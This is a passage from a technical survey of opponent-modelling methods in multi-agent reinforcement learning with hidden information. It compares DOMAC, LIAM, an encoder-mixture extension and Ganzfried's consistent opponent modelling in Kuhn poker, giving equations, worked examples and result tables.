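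The paper's own method learns its model from both players' actions and observations, while each player's policy uses only what that player has seen. In a version of tic-tac-toe where players cannot see each other's marks, the method needed about a quarter as many real interactions as the same policy-learning algorithm without a model. In Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards, the default settings produced a model that could not reliably identify the players' private cards, even though it was trained on both players' observations. The agents then played worse than agents without a model.

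### Training a prediction through the agent's own return

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, train an opponent model without any data about the opponent's actions. Their method, DOMAC, uses agent 1's own reward as the learning signal, on the reasoning that a better prediction should lead to better decisions. The model $\hat\pi_2$ turns agent 1's observation into probabilities for the opponent's actions, and the policy chooses an action for each possible prediction. Agent 1's overall action probabilities are then

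$$\rho(a_1\mid o_1)=\sum_{\hat a_2}\pi_1(a_1\mid o_1,\hat a_2)\,\hat\pi_2(\hat a_2\mid o_1).$$

The policy and the model both train to maximise

$$J=\mathbb E\big[Q_1-\alpha\log\rho(a_1\mid o_1)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of a bonus for random behaviour. The critic's value $Q_1$ is the average of a predicted distribution of returns. The critic takes the observations and actions of agent 1's own team as inputs, but not those of the opponents. If $\psi$ stands for the opponent model's parameters, the gradient is

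$$\nabla_\psi J=\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_\psi\log\rho(a_1\mid o_1)\,\big(Q_1-\alpha\log\rho(a_1\mid o_1)-\alpha\big)\Big].$$

When an action turns out well, this gradient raises the probability of the predictions that make agent 1 choose that action. In the matching game, suppose agent 1's policy copies the predicted action with probability 0.9, and the opponent goes right 80% of the time. Agent 1 earns more by going right than left, so the model learns to predict "right" more often. Without the bonus for random behaviour, it would eventually predict "right" with certainty, because that earns more than predicting the correct probability of 0.8.

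The labels can also be reversed, because nothing in the objective ties the output labelled "left" to the opponent's real action. If the policy usually does the opposite of the prediction, the same training teaches the model to predict left. Agent 1 still goes right 90% of the time and earns an average of 0.74, as before.

DOMAC nevertheless outperformed all the baselines, including MAPPO, when Sun and colleagues tested it on eight tasks covering predator-prey games, the bomb-placing game Pommerman and StarCraft. It performed almost as well as a version that used the opponents' real policies. The table shows how much of the training budget each method needed to match the best performance of a baseline with no opponent model.

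| Task | Baseline | Baseline with opponent model | DOMAC | Real opponent policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five predators, two prey | 77.1% | 45.2% | 30.2% | 16.9% |
| Pommerman, free-for-all | 76.4% | 52.4% | 39.1% | 35.8% |
| StarCraft, 5m_vs_6m | 72.0% | 66.3% | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 90.0% | 87.5% | 70.1% | 46.7% |

DOMAC adds an opponent model and a critic that predicts the distribution of returns. On the two StarCraft maps, adding only the opponent model made little difference. Adding only the critic helped more, reducing the figures to 56.3% and 80.5%. Adding both worked best.

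Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model's outputs represent the opponent's actions. In the larger predator-prey game, where each opponent has five actions, they gave the model 3, 8 or 16 outputs instead of five. All three versions learned more slowly and performed worse. This is weak evidence, since changing the number of outputs also changes how hard the network is to train. In a more direct test, they compared the predictions with the opponents' real policies, which DOMAC never used in training. The KL divergence between the two fell during training. The model matched the opponents' behaviour about as closely as a version that received their real observations, and much more closely than one that received random inputs.

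So the labels appear to have matched the opponent's real actions in that game, even though the objective does not require them to. An agent that cannot check this should treat the prediction as a useful input to its policy, not as a probability distribution over the opponent's actions. The prediction also cannot supply the opponent's next action in a joint-action critic's target, because agent 1 has no record of opponent actions to train such a critic on.

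### Using the opponent's data only in training

An agent can learn what its opponents' behaviour looks like from its own point of view if it has access to their data during training. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called LIAM (local information agent modelling). A recurrent encoder turns agent 1's observations and past actions into a summary, $z_t$. From this summary, a decoder has to reconstruct the opponent's observation and action at the same time step. The loss over an episode of $H$ steps is

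$$\mathcal L=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(\hat o_2(z_t)-o_2^t\big)^2-\log\hat\pi_2(a_2^t\mid z_t)\Big].$$

The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss. After training, LIAM discards the decoder, and agent 1's policy uses $z_t$ alongside its own observation. Agent 1 then needs no information from the opponent. At the start of an episode, $z_t$ can reflect only an average over the possible opponents, and it becomes more specific as agent 1's own observations reveal more about the opponent.

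The opponents followed ten fixed policies in each of three games. In one game, agents collected food on a 20-by-20 grid, and agent 1 could see only four squares in each direction. Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a version that also received the opponents' observations and actions during play, and with an agent that had a recurrent policy but no opponent model. LIAM generally earned higher rewards than the agent without an opponent model, and sometimes did about as well as the version with the extra information. The agent without an opponent model also had memory, so memory alone is unlikely to explain LIAM's advantage.

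Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues extend this approach by combining four encoders, for the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states and agent 1's own future rewards. A gate, trained together with the policy, sets the weight of each encoder's summary. The weights varied between games. In three-card Kuhn poker, the encoders for the opponent's observations and future states had the most influence, probably because they help to infer the hidden card. In two of the other three games, the encoder for future rewards had the most influence.

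The reward encoder is especially relevant to decentralised training because its labels are agent 1's own rewards. To check whether its summary contained information about the opponent, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,600 episodes and tested it on another 400. Using only the summary, the classifier identified agent 1's opponent with accuracy well above chance, and more accurately than it did using the output of an untrained encoder. However, each of the four encoders performed poorly in at least one game when used alone, so future rewards do not fully replace the opponent's data.

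The full mixture matched or outperformed the other methods in most settings, including a football game with six opponents. If an opponent changes after training, neither this method nor LIAM has the labels needed to update the parts that depend on the opponent's data. The maze agents of Petran and Edelkamp would have the same problem because their training labels use the opponent's rewards and the full game state.

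### Hidden cards and missing counts

In a simple matrix game with visible actions, a player can learn a fixed opponent's policy by counting the opponent's actions, as in fictitious play. Ganzfried (2025) notes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that the same method works in a sequential game with no hidden information, with separate counts for each position.

With hidden cards, agent 1 often doesn't know which count to increase. In Kuhn poker, each of two players puts in \$1 and receives one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack. If agent 1 bets another \$1, the opponent can call or fold, and the players show their cards only if the opponent calls. Suppose agent 1 bets 1,000 times with a king, and the opponent calls with a queen 250 times, calls with a jack 100 times and folds 650 times. If agent 1 counts only the hands in which it sees the opponent's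 card, the opponent appears to call every time with either card.

The rules of the deal make it possible to correct this. When agent 1 has the king, the opponent has the queen in about 500 of the 1,000 hands and the jack in the rest. The opponent therefore calls about 50% of the time with a queen and 20% of the time with a jack.

Bayesian Best Response, an established approach, instead draws a small number of strategies at random before play begins, then weights them by Bayes' rule, as MBOM does with its levels. Ganzfried shows that the mixture may never approach the opponent's real strategy, even in rock-paper-scissors. One reason, which also applies to MBOM, is that a mixture cannot fall outside the range of the strategies it combines.

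The method can also fail when some mixture of the sampled strategies would match the opponent's strategy exactly. Suppose the opponent chooses uniformly and the samples are as follows.

| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The plain average of the three strategies is exactly uniform. But Bayes' rule assumes that one of the three is the real strategy, and A fits uniform play slightly better than C does. After 300 rounds with 100 of each move, A has 99.8% of the weight, so the model settles on a rock probability of 0.2 instead of 0.33.

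### What consistent opponent modelling guarantees

Ganzfried's method searches over all possible strategies. Let $r$ be a sequence of opponent actions, together with the private information on which the opponent acts, and let $y_r$ be the product of the opponent's probabilities for those actions. After hand $t$, let $O_t$ be the set of sequences consistent with what agent 1 saw. The method finds the most probable strategy by maximising

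$$\sum_r(\alpha_r-1)\log y_r+\sum_t\log\Big(\sum_{r\in O_t}q_r\,y_r\Big),$$

subject to the constraint that the values $y_r$ form a valid strategy. The first sum expresses agent 1's prior beliefs, with a larger $\alpha_r$ giving more prior weight to sequence $r$. In the second, each hand counts towards every sequence that could have produced it, and $q_r$ gives the relative probability of the cards involved. If agent 1 has a king and the opponent folds, for instance, the hand is evidence of folding with either a queen or a jack. If every $\alpha_r$ is at least 1, the problem is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one and standard optimisation methods can find it.

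Ganzfried proves that the estimate converges to the opponent's real strategy with probability 1 under the following conditions:

- The opponent's strategy is fixed, and every $\alpha_r$ is at least 1.
- Agent 1 has a set of strategies that can distinguish between any two opponent strategies. This means that the two would produce different observation frequencies against at least one strategy in the set.
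- Agent 1 keeps playing each strategy in that set in a positive share of hands over the long run.

Responding optimally to the current model does not ensure that the last condition holds. If agent 1 always checks (declines to bet) in Kuhn poker, it never finds out how the opponent would respond to a bet. Agent 1 may therefore have to accept lower rewards in some hands to gather information.

Even if agent 1 reaches every situation in which the opponent acts, it may be unable to tell which strategy the opponent is using. In a different game, for example, the opponent receives a high or a low card with equal probability and either raises or passes, and agent 1 never sees the card or any result that depends on it. An opponent that raises only with high cards looks the same as one that raises only with low cards, since both raise half the time. No amount of data would distinguish them, as with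 the two explanations of the matching game.

In Kuhn poker, Ganzfried drew 100 fixed opponents from the new method's assumed prior and played 3,000 hands against each. By the end, the method earned an average of \$0.573 per hand, compared with \$0.557 for Bayesian Best Response with ten sampled strategies. The best response to each opponent's actual strategy would have earned \$0.576, and the most profitable Nash equilibrium strategy \$0.173. Bayesian Best Response achieved about 95% of the possible gain over equilibrium play, even though its model is not guaranteed to converge. In larger games, ten samples would cover the possible strategies less well. The new method also gives old and new hands equal weight, so it would lag behind a learning opponent much as fictitious play does.

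### The access each method still needs

| Method | Opponent's actions | Opponent's observations or cards | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NashDreamer* | In training | In training | One program trains both players |
| DOMAC | Not needed | Not needed | Own team's observations and actions in training |
| LIAM | In training | In training | Training opponents similar to later ones |
| Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues | In training | In training | Future states in training, and similar opponents later |
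| Ganzfried | As the game reveals them | As the game reveals them | The rules, card probabilities and enough variety in agent 1's play |

DOMAC needs the least access to the opponent, but it does not guarantee that its predictions describe the opponent's real actions. Ganzfried's method does, but only for a fixed opponent in a game whose rules agent 1 knows. Of these five methods, only *NashDreamer* was designed for opponents that learn, and it requires centralised training. DOMAC trains on recent play, so it might cope with an opponent that changes slowly, but Sun and colleagues leave changing opponents to future work.
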